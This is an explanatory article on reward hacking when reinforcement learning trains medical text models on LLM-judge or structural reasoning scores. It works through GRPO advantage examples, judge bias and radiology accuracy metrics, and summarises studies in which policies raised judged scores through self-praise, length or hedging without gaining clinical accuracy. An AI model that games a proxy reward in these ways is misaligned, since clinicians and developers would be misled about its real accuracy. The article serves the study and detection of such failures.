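# Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Text Generation: When Judged Reasoning Improves and Clinical Accuracy Does Not

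## How reinforcement learning can raise a score without raising accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a text-generating model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic or code, the score is easy to trust. Most professional writing can't be checked this way, so developers train on a substitute score, which can rise while the quality it is meant to measure, such as accuracy, stays the same.

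Suppose a team trains a model to write out its reasoning about a chest X-ray and then write a report. A second language model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1, and that score is part of the reward that training maximises. During training, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But when radiologists compare the reports with a set of known cases, the model misses as many effusions and collapsed lungs as it did at the start. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the team wanted, how it measured accuracy, and which features of the text raised the score.

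### Policies, rewards and marks for reasoning

The model being trained is usually called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every text it could write, and running it draws a sample from that distribution. The *reward* is the number that the scoring procedure assigns to a sample. The *target property* is what developers want from the model, which in the X-ray case might be agreement between the stated findings and an expert's. A reward is a *proxy* for the target when it is easier to compute but can diverge from it. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that leave the target no better, or make it worse. The term does not imply intent. A policy can develop habits simply because samples with those habits scored higher.

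Most scores for reasoning come from either an *LLM judge* or a *structural proxy*. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's text. In *UR²-MLLM* (2026), a study of radiology report generation, GPT-4o graded each *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before its report, from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, including coherence and clinical plausibility. A structural proxy is a score computed from the form of the text, such as its tags, length or numbered steps, regardless of its meaning. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a format reward that was 1 if the output had every required field in the right order and 0 otherwise.

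*RadReason* (2025), which trains a model to evaluate radiology reports, rewards reasoning that explicitly discusses six types of clinical error, such as omissions and wrong locations. A text could discuss all six and be wrong about each, but the system also has a separate reward for accuracy.

### How clinical accuracy becomes a number

The simplest way to score a diagnosis is to check whether the model's final diagnosis exactly matches the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar measure, final-diagnosis accuracy, and a separate score for the differential, the list of candidate diagnoses that a doctor draws up first.

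A radiology report makes many statements, so researchers score it against a reference report using F1. Precision is the share of the model's findings that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's findings that appear in the model's report. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference lists an effusion, an enlarged heart and edema, and the model's report lists an effusion and pneumonia, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4.

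*CheXbert F1* measures how closely the labels for a generated report match those for the reference report. The labels come from CheXbert, a language model built by Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020). It reads a chest X-ray report and marks 13 observations, such as edema or consolidation, as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. A fourteenth label stands for "no finding". Micro-averaged F1 pools all the label decisions, so common findings affect it most. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the scores for each label, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

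*RadGraph F1* captures more of a report's content than the CheXbert labels do. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), a model first turns each report into a graph, with clinical entities as nodes and the relations between them as edges. The metric then computes one F1 score for entities and one for relations and averages the two. A report that puts an effusion on the wrong side can have perfect CheXbert labels, because none of the 14 labels records the side, but it would normally lose points on RadGraph F1.

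Both metrics are also proxies. They compare the generated report with a reference report without using the image, so mistakes in the reference cause errors in the score. The extraction step adds more errors. Smit and colleagues' labeller reached an average F1 of 0.798 against radiologists' labels, close to a radiologist's 0.805, but its F1 on individual labels ranged from 0.940 for atelectasis (partial lung collapse) down to 0.534 for the catch-all "pleural other". The extractor in *RadGraph* (2021) scored 0.94 on entities and 0.82 on relations in reports from one hospital dataset, and 0.91 and 0.73 in those from another.

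Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, tested how closely such metrics track expert opinion. Radiologists marked the clinically significant errors in 624 candidate reports, and the team computed the rank correlation between each metric and the error count. A good metric should have a clearly negative correlation, because higher scores should go with fewer errors. The correlation was −0.011 for RadGraph F1, indistinguishable from zero, and +0.074 for CheXbert F1, slightly in the wrong direction. Even the best metric, GREEN, which uses a language model to count matched findings and errors, reached only −0.183. These figures pool reports on different patients, and complicated cases may attract both more errors and more matched labels, so they probably understate how well the metrics rank several reports on one image. They are still a reason to be cautious about small differences in score.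 The problem gets worse when a metric is also used as the reward. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained on RadGraph F1 and got reports less than half as long as before.

Training a model to write readable reasoning can leave these measures flat even without reinforcement learning. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, trained one model to imitate reports and another to imitate written diagnostic reasoning followed by the report. Both models had a macro F1 of 0.412 over the 14 CheXbert labels. The reasoning model had a higher micro F1 (0.545 versus 0.537) but scored lower on RadGraph F1 (0.227 versus 0.243) and GREEN (0.314 versus 0.335).

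### A worked example of the GRPO update

Many of these systems use *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G texts for the same prompt, scores each one, and uses the group's own average as the point of comparison. The *advantage* of text i, with reward rᵢ, is

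$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of texts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of texts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. In the basic version, every token (word or piece of a word) in a text gets the same advantage. If a report's reasoning scores well enough to give the report a positive advantage, training therefore also reinforces any wrong finding in it.

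Suppose four reports on one X-ray all have an accuracy of 0.6, and the judge scores their reasoning 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The reward is accuracy plus 0.5 times the reasoning score.

| Report | Accuracy | Reasoning score | Reward, weight 0.5 | Advantage | Reward, weight 0.05 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | −1.26 | 0.620 | −1.26 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.63 | 0.625 | −0.63 |
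| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.635 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.640 | 1.26 |

With the weight at 0.5, the mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.079. Report D's reward is 0.1 above the mean, or about 1.26 standard deviations (0.1 / 0.079). Accuracy contributes 0.6 to every reward and 0.6 to the mean, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Which reports become more likely therefore depends only on the reasoning score.

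Making the reasoning score a small part of the reward offers no protection in this group. Cutting its weight from 0.5 to 0.05 makes both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states more generally that multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its standardised value within a group. Practical implementations depart from this very slightly. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, adds 0.0001 to the denominator to prevent division by zero, which in the example would make report D's advantage 1.263 at the larger weight and 1.249 at the smaller.

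Groups in which every sample gets the same accuracy score are common, especially when accuracy is an exact match. If a policy gets a case right 90% of the time and the samples are independent, all the samples in a group of eight will be right about 43% of the time. They will all be wrong equally often on a case the policy gets wrong 90% of the time. In all these groups, any differences in the reasoning reward determine the whole update, so accuracy can drift.

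The weight matters once accuracy varies within the group. For example, if the four reasoning scores stay the same but the accuracies are 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the report with the highest reasoning score is the least accurate.

| Report | Accuracy | Reasoning score | Advantage, weight 1 | Advantage, weight 0.5 | Advantage, weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
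| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.41 |

When the reasoning score has a weight of 1, training pushes the policy away from its most accurate report and towards its least accurate one. At a weight of 0.5, the two reports tie, because a gap of 0.2 in accuracy exactly offsets half of a gap of 0.4 in reasoning score. At a weight of 0.05, accuracy determines the direction of the update. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves more generally that when two rewards disagree about two outputs, rescaling the rewards can flip which output GRPO favours. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that a component on a large scale dominates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so a widely spread reasoning score also reduces the effect of a given difference in accuracy on the update.

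Real training runs mix both kinds of group, and in these runs the weight can matter less than its size suggests. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Only lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference on AIME, a set of competition problems that was the hardest benchmark. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to satisfy than the correctness reward. With equal weights, GRPO cut the share of overlong AIME answers from 85.6% to 2.1%, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%.

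Some variants of GRPO make the weight effective again by dropping the standard deviation from the formula, so that a tenfold cut in weight shrinks the advantages in a tied group tenfold. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where a model calls software tools, the policy never learned the required format, with 0% of outputs complying, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Their own method standardises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards, so a small weight shrinks the advantages in tied groups relative to the rest of the batch. It did better on most of their tests, but the easy length reward still reached its maximum first. Granting the length reward only to correct answers helped more, and combined with their method it brought AIME accuracy to 57.7%.

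### Quality, bias and noise in a judge's score

The arithmetic shows how a reasoning score can come to steer training. Whether that does any harm depends on what the score contains. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{target quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

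Bias is the part of the judge's score that comes from features irrelevant to the target, such as length, flattery or a confident closing line. Noise is variation in the score that doesn't depend on such features. They define reward hacking as a rise in expected bias during training while expected target quality stays flat or falls.

To a first approximation, an update makes a feature of the text more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward across the policy's samples. That covariance is the sum of the feature's covariances with the three terms: quality, bias and noise. Noise unrelated to the feature averages out over many groups, but bias does not, because it is tied to something the policy can repeat. Optimisation therefore mainly raises the score through bias when some samples have the favoured feature and others lack it, the judge credits the feature consistently, and differences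 in target quality are too small or too rare to outweigh it. The tied group in the first table is the extreme case because, if accuracy is the target, the quality term is constant and any difference in score between reports D and A is bias or noise.

Output length is a familiar natural example. *UR²-MLLM* reports that the variant with the highest coherence scores also produced longer outputs, and attributes part of that variant's advantage to LLM judges' known tendency to favour length.

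Natural biases are hard to separate from one another, so Wang and colleagues planted their own. One judge scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A second judge looked for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward when it found it. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tracked the two scores separately. On HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted bias. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. With a bonus for certain words, it rose to 44.4, a much smaller gain than without the bonus. The rubric score also comes from an LLM judge and may have biases nobody planted, but the comparison between runs holds those constant.

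A biased judge makes hacking possible, but the policy's own samples determine whether and when it happens. The timing varied widely, in a way that fits the covariance argument. Bonuses for features that already correlated with good answers took hold early, as with blessing phrases on the health data at around step 68. The bonus for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers early in training, took until about step 460. In two of the eight settings no hacking appeared, perhaps because the policy almost never produced the feature, so there was little for the bonus to reinforce.

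### Overoptimisation before LLM judges

The general pattern predates LLM judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then trained the policy against a proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall or made it milder.

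They also worked out a simple case that shows how much of a higher score to believe. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, then selecting for a high proxy score buys true quality only in the proportion

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

Half of the apparent gain is real if the variances are equal, and none is if quality does not vary, as in the tied group above. But under these assumptions true quality never declines as long as it varies, so error of this kind cannot explain the fall they observed. They attribute most of the fall to the policy producing text for which the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better in the proxy's training data, but added length may stop helping well before the policy stops adding it.

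*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since taken the amount of preference data into account. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the distance the policy may move and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving further than the data support adds no benefit and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Because the dependence is logarithmic, ten times as much data lets the policy usefully move only slightly further.

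### Three explanations for a higher score with unchanged accuracy

When the reasoning score rises but measured accuracy does not, training may still have made the reasoning clearer, shorter or easier to check. *Med3D-R1* (2026), on 3D medical scans, added a reward for consistency and had a radiologist with ten years' experience rate the reasoning with and without it. The clarity rating rose from 3.14 to 3.48 and the conciseness rating from 3.26 to 3.50. The radiologist also rated clinical correctness higher, so this is not an example of flat accuracy, but it shows that a reward on reasoning can produce gains a specialist recognises. Such gains can have practical value. In a paired review by Huang and colleagues, reviewers caught more erroneous reports when they could also read the model's region-by-region reasoning, though the review took longer.

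The second possibility is that the model exploited the scorer, as in the self-praise experiment, by adding features to the text that the judge or the formula rewards but that no user of the report would value.

The third possibility is that accuracy did improve but the test did not detect it. The test set may be too small to detect a gain of that size. Huang and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.412 for the model with written reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.383 to 0.423, so an improvement of one point could easily go undetected. The metric may also not measure what improved. For example, CheXbert F1 does not rise when a model learns to put effusions on the correct side.

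The three can occur together, and one set of numbers may not be enough to tell them apart. *Med3D-R1* also used an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3. The judge's rating of the quality of the differential diagnosis rose by 0.90, while the radiologist's rose by 0.27. The differential diagnosis does seem to have improved. The rest of the judge's increase could come from bias, or from the judge using a wider range of the scale than the radiologist does.

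Exploitation is reward hacking under any sensible choice of target, while an undetected gain in accuracy is not, regardless of the test result. Whether better readability counts depends on what someone has specified as the target, because reward hacking is a relation between a proxy and a target. If a hospital wanted only more accurate diagnoses, a policy that raised its reward through clearer prose has raised the proxy without improving the target. This is reward hacking even though nobody is worse off. If the hospital wanted accurate reports that a colleague can check quickly, the same training run has delivered part of what it asked for.

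Whether training succeeded can also depend on what it was meant to improve. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO made chest X-ray reports clinically more accurate, but the results were nearly identical whether or not training could alter the part of the model that processes the image, and the model's internal representation of abnormalities improved little. The reward worked if the goal was better reports, but mostly did not if the goal was a model that recognises more in the image.

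A declared target can also be part of the reward. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted reasoning that helps a second, fixed model reach the right answer in mathematics and code. They multiply the reasoning score by the measured change in that model's success rate when it receives the reasoning, and add the product to a reward for correctness, so reasoning that reads well but doesn't change the success rate gets no extra reward. One of their three models averaged 69.2% accuracy in mathematics when trained this way, compared with 64.7% when trained on correctness alone.

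Definitions also differ on how bad the outcome must be to count as reward hacking. Wang and colleagues' definition includes cases where quality stays flat while bias rises. Aouad and colleagues equate reward hacking with overoptimisation, which they describe as a regime in which raising the proxy makes the true reward strictly worse. By that definition, a model whose accuracy stays the same is not reward hacking. The broader definition suits clinical work better, because a team that trains for accuracy and gets only higher scores has a problem whether or not accuracy also fell. But it requires the team to name its target before seeing the results. Otherwise the team could count almost any rise in a score as success, because some property of the text will have improved along with it.

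## Clinical reasoning scored by a language model

To find out how a reasoning reward affects accuracy, researchers can train the same model with and without it, then measure both the reasoning and the diagnoses. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for heart disease in *EvidenceRL*. Their models read the records of intensive-care patients, wrote out their reasoning and ranked five diagnoses. The team trained on 3,700 cases and tested on 1,000 others, taking the reference diagnoses from the disease codes in each patient's hospital record. They measured accuracy as F1 over the top three diagnoses, using a language model to decide whether a predicted diagnosis meant the same as a recorded one.

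### A grounding reward that cost some accuracy

The reasoning reward measured *grounding*, which is how well the patient's record supports the reasoning. The scorer was an entailment model, a language model trained to estimate whether one text supports or contradicts another. It does a job similar to an LLM judge's, but it outputs probabilities and doesn't follow a grading prompt. For each section of the record, such as the physical examination or the imaging reports, it computed

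$$\text{grounding} = P(\text{section supports reasoning}) - P(\text{section contradicts reasoning})$$

The reward used the section with the strongest result, whether support or contradiction. A trace could therefore score well if one section clearly supported it, even if another mildly contradicted it. The total reward gave grounding twice the weight of correctness.

The table gives results for three models, with grounding averaged over all sections and both measures multiplied by 100.

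| Model and measure | Before training | Rewards for format and correctness | Grounding reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, F1 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, grounding | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, F1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, grounding | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, F1 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grounding | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

Adding the grounding reward raised grounding by 12 to 21 points and lowered F1 by 3 to 5 points. The 95% confidence intervals on the final F1 scores are about ±1.3 points, so the choice of test cases probably doesn't explain the drop, although the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. Tamo and colleagues say that their method improves grounding "without sacrificing task accuracy", which is true compared with the untrained models. But with the grounding reward, the two Gemma models kept less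 than half of the accuracy gain they showed when trained on correctness alone.

The extra grounding seems to be at least partly real. Tamo and colleagues rescored the trained models with a second entailment model that had supplied no reward, and the share of predictions that were both correct and supported by the record still rose by 1 to 16 points across five models. With the scorer used in training, the rise was 5 to 30 points. They attribute the smaller gains to the second scorer's lack of biomedical training, but some of the difference could also come from the policy adapting to the first scorer. Most likely, the reward improved grounding but reduced accuracy. A doctor may prefer a diagnosis with traceable support, but might not be willing to lose three to five points of F1 for it.

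A second experiment in the same study came closer to raising the score without changing accuracy. The team used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without scoring new samples during training. They chose the pairs by the entailment model's grounding score alone, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Across six models, grounding rose by 16 to 35 points, while diagnostic F1 rose by 0 to 2.1 points. These results can't show whether the models used the evidence better or learned to write text that scores well, because the team used the same entailment model to choose the pairs and measure the result. The preferred answers also often came from a different model, so some of the change may come from imitating a stronger model's writing.

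### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

A reasoning reward can also raise accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) used American College of Radiology guidelines, which rate whether a scan suits a condition and explain why. The model had to assign each scan one of three ratings: "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate". The data consisted of about 1,800 ratings for 30 conditions, with 70% of the ratings used for training.

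The researchers trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The baseline was rewarded only for giving the correct rating and using the required format. A second version had the same rewards but could also read summaries of the studies that the guidelines cite. The other two could read the summaries and also had a reasoning reward. For one, a small language model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, compared the reasoning trace with the experts' explanation and scored it from 0 to 1 for shared concepts, logical consistency and use of evidence. For the other, a formula measured the similarity between the trace and the experts' explanation, and the score counted only if the rating was correct.

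| Version | Macro F1 (%) | Weighted F1 (%) | Judged reasoning (0–10) | Overlap with experts' medical terms (F1, %) | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.5 | 37.1 | 5.64 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Study summaries added | 45.6 | 56.6 | 7.28 | 61.2 | 1.2 |
| Summaries and language-model reward | 52.7 | 65.6 | 7.57 | 65.4 | 1.8 |
| Summaries and similarity reward | 51.6 | 65.6 | 7.67 | 65.5 | 1.3 |

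Most of the improvement over the baseline came from the summaries, which raised macro F1 by 12.1 points and the judged score by 1.64. The language-model reward then added 7.1 points of macro F1 but only 0.29 to the judged score. In *EvidenceRL*, by contrast, the reasoning score changed much more than accuracy. The two versions with reasoning rewards did not differ significantly in accuracy. On four conditions not seen in training, these two versions reached macro F1 scores of 46.6% and 44.5%, compared with 40.5% for the version with summaries alone.

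Much of this is probably due to the reference text. The experts' explanations support the correct rating, so a reasoning trace that resembles them tends to reach that rating. Rewarding resemblance therefore also partly rewards accuracy, and it gives the policy more detailed feedback than marking the rating right or wrong. A judge that scores reasoning on clarity or plausibility, without a reference, doesn't provide this feedback.

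The similarity reward has the form

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(g_i, t_j)$$

The first factor is 1 if the rating is correct and 0 otherwise. Each vector gᵢ represents the meaning of one of the N sentences in the experts' reasoning, and each vector tⱼ represents the meaning of a sentence in the model's trace. The formula takes each expert sentence's similarity to the closest sentence in the trace, then averages these similarities.

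Multiplying the reasoning score by correctness prevents the policy from earning reward for a wrong answer. Suppose instead that the reward is a sum, with 1 for a correct answer plus the reasoning score at a weight of 2, the weight *EvidenceRL* gave to grounding. A wrong answer with a reasoning score of 0.9 then earns 1.8, while a right answer with a reasoning score of 0.3 earns 1.6, so training favours the wrong one. With multiplication, the wrong answer earns 0 and the right one earns a positive reward.

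The effect is largest when every sample in a group is wrong, which is common on hard cases. With an added reasoning score, GRPO reinforces the best-argued wrong answers, and the policy learns to argue for them more persuasively. With the multiplied score, all the samples earn 0, so this part of the reward produces no update.

The multiplication leaves other weaknesses in place. When every answer in a group is right, the reasoning score again decides the whole update, so the policy can still learn whatever raises that score. Each expert sentence is scored only on its best match in the trace, so an extra sentence can raise the score but never lower it. Padding and false statements therefore go unpenalised as long as the final rating is correct. A lucky guess also receives the reasoning reward, and always guessing "usually not appropriate" would match about 64% of the ratings in the data. On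 cases that the policy always gets wrong, sound partial reasoning receives no reward.

The experiment doesn't show how much the multiplication helped, because the two reasoning rewards differ both in the scorer and in how they combine its score with correctness. Either difference could have offset the other. A clean test would use the same scorer for both rewards and compare adding its score to correctness with multiplying the two. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues improved accuracy by granting a length reward only to correct answers, which suggests that the multiplication can matter.

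### A radiologist and a language model rate the same reasoning

*Med3D-R1* trained a model to choose which of four abnormalities was present in a three-dimensional chest scan. It added a reward for reasoning to the reward for a correct answer. A reward model trained on general, non-medical data scored the reasoning by comparing it with the radiologist's report on the scan. To limit the influence of the reward model's non-medical preferences, the researchers rounded its scores to a few levels, such as 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Rounding removes small score differences caused by style when both scores round to the same level, but it enlarges a small difference that crosses a boundary.

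With this reward, the radiologist's rating of clinical correctness rose from 3.13 to 3.53 on a scale from 0 to 5. This was the largest of the radiologist's four gains; the smallest was 0.24 in the table of ratings but 0.21 in the text. DeepSeek-V3's rating of clinical correctness rose from 3.53 to 4.29, and its four gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.90. The average gain over the four criteria was 0.61 in DeepSeek-V3's ratings and 0.31 in the radiologist's. If the radiologist is taken as the standard, DeepSeek-V3's ratings were right about the direction of the change but overstated its size roughly twofold.

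Diagnostic accuracy also rose during reinforcement learning, from 27.12% to 41.92% on one set of scans and from 26.60% to 44.99% on another. Random guessing would score 25%. This stage of training also rewarded correct answers, and the comparison with and without the consistency reward covers only the ratings, so the gain in accuracy can't be credited to that reward. Nearly all of the gain also appeared when the trained model was not told to reason first, with accuracies of 40.30% and 43.75%.

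The ratings fit the explanation that the reward improved something valuable other than accuracy, since a specialist also saw the improvement. Bias may account for some of the larger gain in DeepSeek-V3's ratings, and the researchers warn that a general-purpose reward model may favour explanations that are fluent but weakly supported. It is unclear whether accuracy would have been different without the consistency reward.

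### Differences too small for the judge to measure

In *UR²-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o only to evaluate reasoning, not to supply any of the reward. Their training rewarded chest X-ray reports for format, agreement with the reference report's disease labels, coherence between the reasoning and the report, and pointing to the right part of the image. GPT-4o then rated 50 reports from each of three variants on a scale from 1 to 5.

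| Variant | Average rating | Clinical plausibility | Calibration of uncertainty | CheXbert macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.38 | 13.55 |
| After training with all rewards | 2.38 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 13.96 |
| After training without the image-region reward | 2.40 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 13.00 |

The variants' averages differ by at most 0.07. On any one criterion, the standard error of a variant's mean was as high as 0.11, so two variants would have to differ by about 0.3 for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from noise. Of the differences in clinical plausibility and calibration, only the drop in plausibility from 2.26 to 1.92 is that large. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the ratings as a profile of each variant, not a ranking. Length complicates the profile too, because it partly explains why the variant without the image-region reward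 was rated highest for how well the reasoning supported the report's conclusion.

Neither the average rating nor macro F1 changed much, so this is not a case of a higher score with unchanged accuracy. The explanation that fits best is that the test was too weak to detect a modest change. The coherence reward is a partial exception. The policy trained on it, yet GPT-4o's coherence rating went from 3.06 to 3.00, so that rating did not reflect whatever the reward measured.

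The model used hedging phrases more often after reinforcement learning. "Appears" occurred 2.03 times per thousand words in the radiologists' reports, 4.34 times in the model's output before reinforcement learning and 8.11 times afterwards. The corresponding rates for "suggestive of" were 0.49, 2.17 and 4.74. GPT-4o's rating for calibration, which is supposed to credit hedging only where the evidence is uncertain, also rose slightly. The rise is too small to support a conclusion, but if GPT-4o's rating were the reward, a rise like this would be worth having a radiologist check.

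A judge can also give the same answer different scores on repeated runs. In *Graph of States* (2026), researchers had a language model score identical diagnostic answers five times, and the scores were inconsistent for four of the ten cases, a very small sample. They also found that judges preferred longer answers at the expense of diagnostic accuracy. If such a judge supplied the reward, its preference for length would matter more than its inconsistency, because the inconsistency is mostly noise and the preference is a bias.

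### Accuracy and reasoning that improve together

Some clinical models improve in both accuracy and judged reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) studied small language models that identify diseases from the text of radiology reports. The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples, then applied GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format only. Classification improved, and language models scored the reasoning higher on recall and comprehensiveness. Fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning produced even stronger reasoning, but someone had to supply those examples.

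No reward depended on the content of the reasoning, so the policy had no direct incentive to raise the judge's ratings, and exploitation of the judge is an unlikely explanation for the increase. The judge could still have been wrong about the improvement, for instance if the traces changed in length, and the researchers acknowledge that its ratings may be biased. But the result shows that training for correct answers can also lead to better-rated reasoning. A study that adds a reasoning reward should therefore compare its model with one trained on accuracy alone, because accuracy training may produce some of the same gains.

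In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for multiple-choice medical questions. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 10 points for the right choice, 1 point for putting intuitive and analytical reasoning in separate labelled sections, and 0.5 for a conclusion that referred back to the analysis. They added up to 0.5 more based on the share of text that was relevant, to discourage lapses such as switching languages. No language model was used to calculate the reward. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5 counted features of the reasoning, such as medically sound claims and links to facts about the patient.

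The table compares this reward with ordinary GRPO. Both versions started from a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. All the training questions came from MedQA.

| Test and measure | Ordinary GRPO | Structured reward |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, accuracy (%) | 51.07 | 53.07 |
| MedQA, sound medical claims | 11.09 | 12.95 |
| MedQA, links to patient facts | 4.72 | 5.76 |
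| MedMCQA, accuracy (%) | 48.86 | 58.10 |
| MedMCQA, sound medical claims | 7.66 | 9.15 |
| MedMCQA, links to patient facts | 2.31 | 5.47 |
| MedXpertQA, accuracy (%) | 12.64 | 16.14 |
| MedXpertQA, sound medical claims | 12.07 | 10.66 |
| MedXpertQA, links to patient facts | 4.42 | 5.15 |

The size of the accuracy reward helps explain why rewarding form did no visible harm here. A wrong answer earns at most 2 points and a right one at least 10, so in any group that contains both, GRPO always scores the right answers higher, as it would if the reward for form were multiplied by correctness. Form alone determines the update only when a group's answers are all right or all wrong.

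The gains in accuracy are the stronger evidence, because anyone can check a multiple-choice answer against the key. The counts are harder to interpret because they are totals per response, which gives longer responses more chances to score. Gu and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO shortened responses much more than the structured reward did. Both trained models answered more questions correctly than the untrained model, but they also made more unsupported or invented claims. With the structured reward, the number of such claims per response rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on MedQA and from 0.40 to 0.66 on MedMCQA. With ordinary GRPO, it rose to 0.81 on both tests.

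### Reasoning that agrees with its own diagnosis

Several of these systems reward a trace for being consistent with the final answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *HERO* how little such consistency guarantees. Their model first describes the findings in a chest X-ray, then lists which of 14 standard labels apply. To measure consistency, they used CheXbert to extract labels from the description and compared them with the model's own list. The micro F1 was 0.980, close to perfect agreement.

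Yet 51% of the diseases that the description called present or possible were not positive in the radiologist's report. If a description invents an effusion and the list that follows includes it, the two agree but both are wrong. Not all of the 51% was invented, since the figure includes cautious phrases about diseases that the model only considered possible, and diseases that the radiologist may have seen but not mentioned. But measuring agreement between the description and the list can't separate these cases from invented ones, because it doesn't check either against the patient's condition.

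Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a faithfulness score that depends on the reference labels. It is high when the description, the list and the reference agree that a disease is present, or when the model correctly leaves it out or rules it out. It is low when the model lists a disease that the reference lacks or misses one that the reference contains. The score C enters training in two ways. It is one component of the reward, and it also sets a factor that scales the whole update for a report:

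$$\phi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (C - \delta)}}$$

Here δ is a threshold for the score and γ controls how sharply the factor rises around it. Applying this factor differs from multiplying the reward by correctness because it shrinks updates in both directions. A poorly supported report gets less reinforcement when its advantage is positive, as intended, but also less discouragement when its advantage is negative. The reward itself has to steer the policy away from such reports.

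The system also computes separate advantages for the description and the list, so rewards for the description's quality affect only the description's tokens and don't reinforce a wrong diagnosis in the list.

The results were better than those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Fine-tuned Qwen | *HERO* |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 of the listed labels against the reference | 0.535 | 0.607 |
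| Consistency between description and list | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.647 | 0.773 |
| Share of reference diseases found in both description and list | 0.415 | 0.611 |
| Share of described diseases not positive in the reference | 0.516 | 0.510 |

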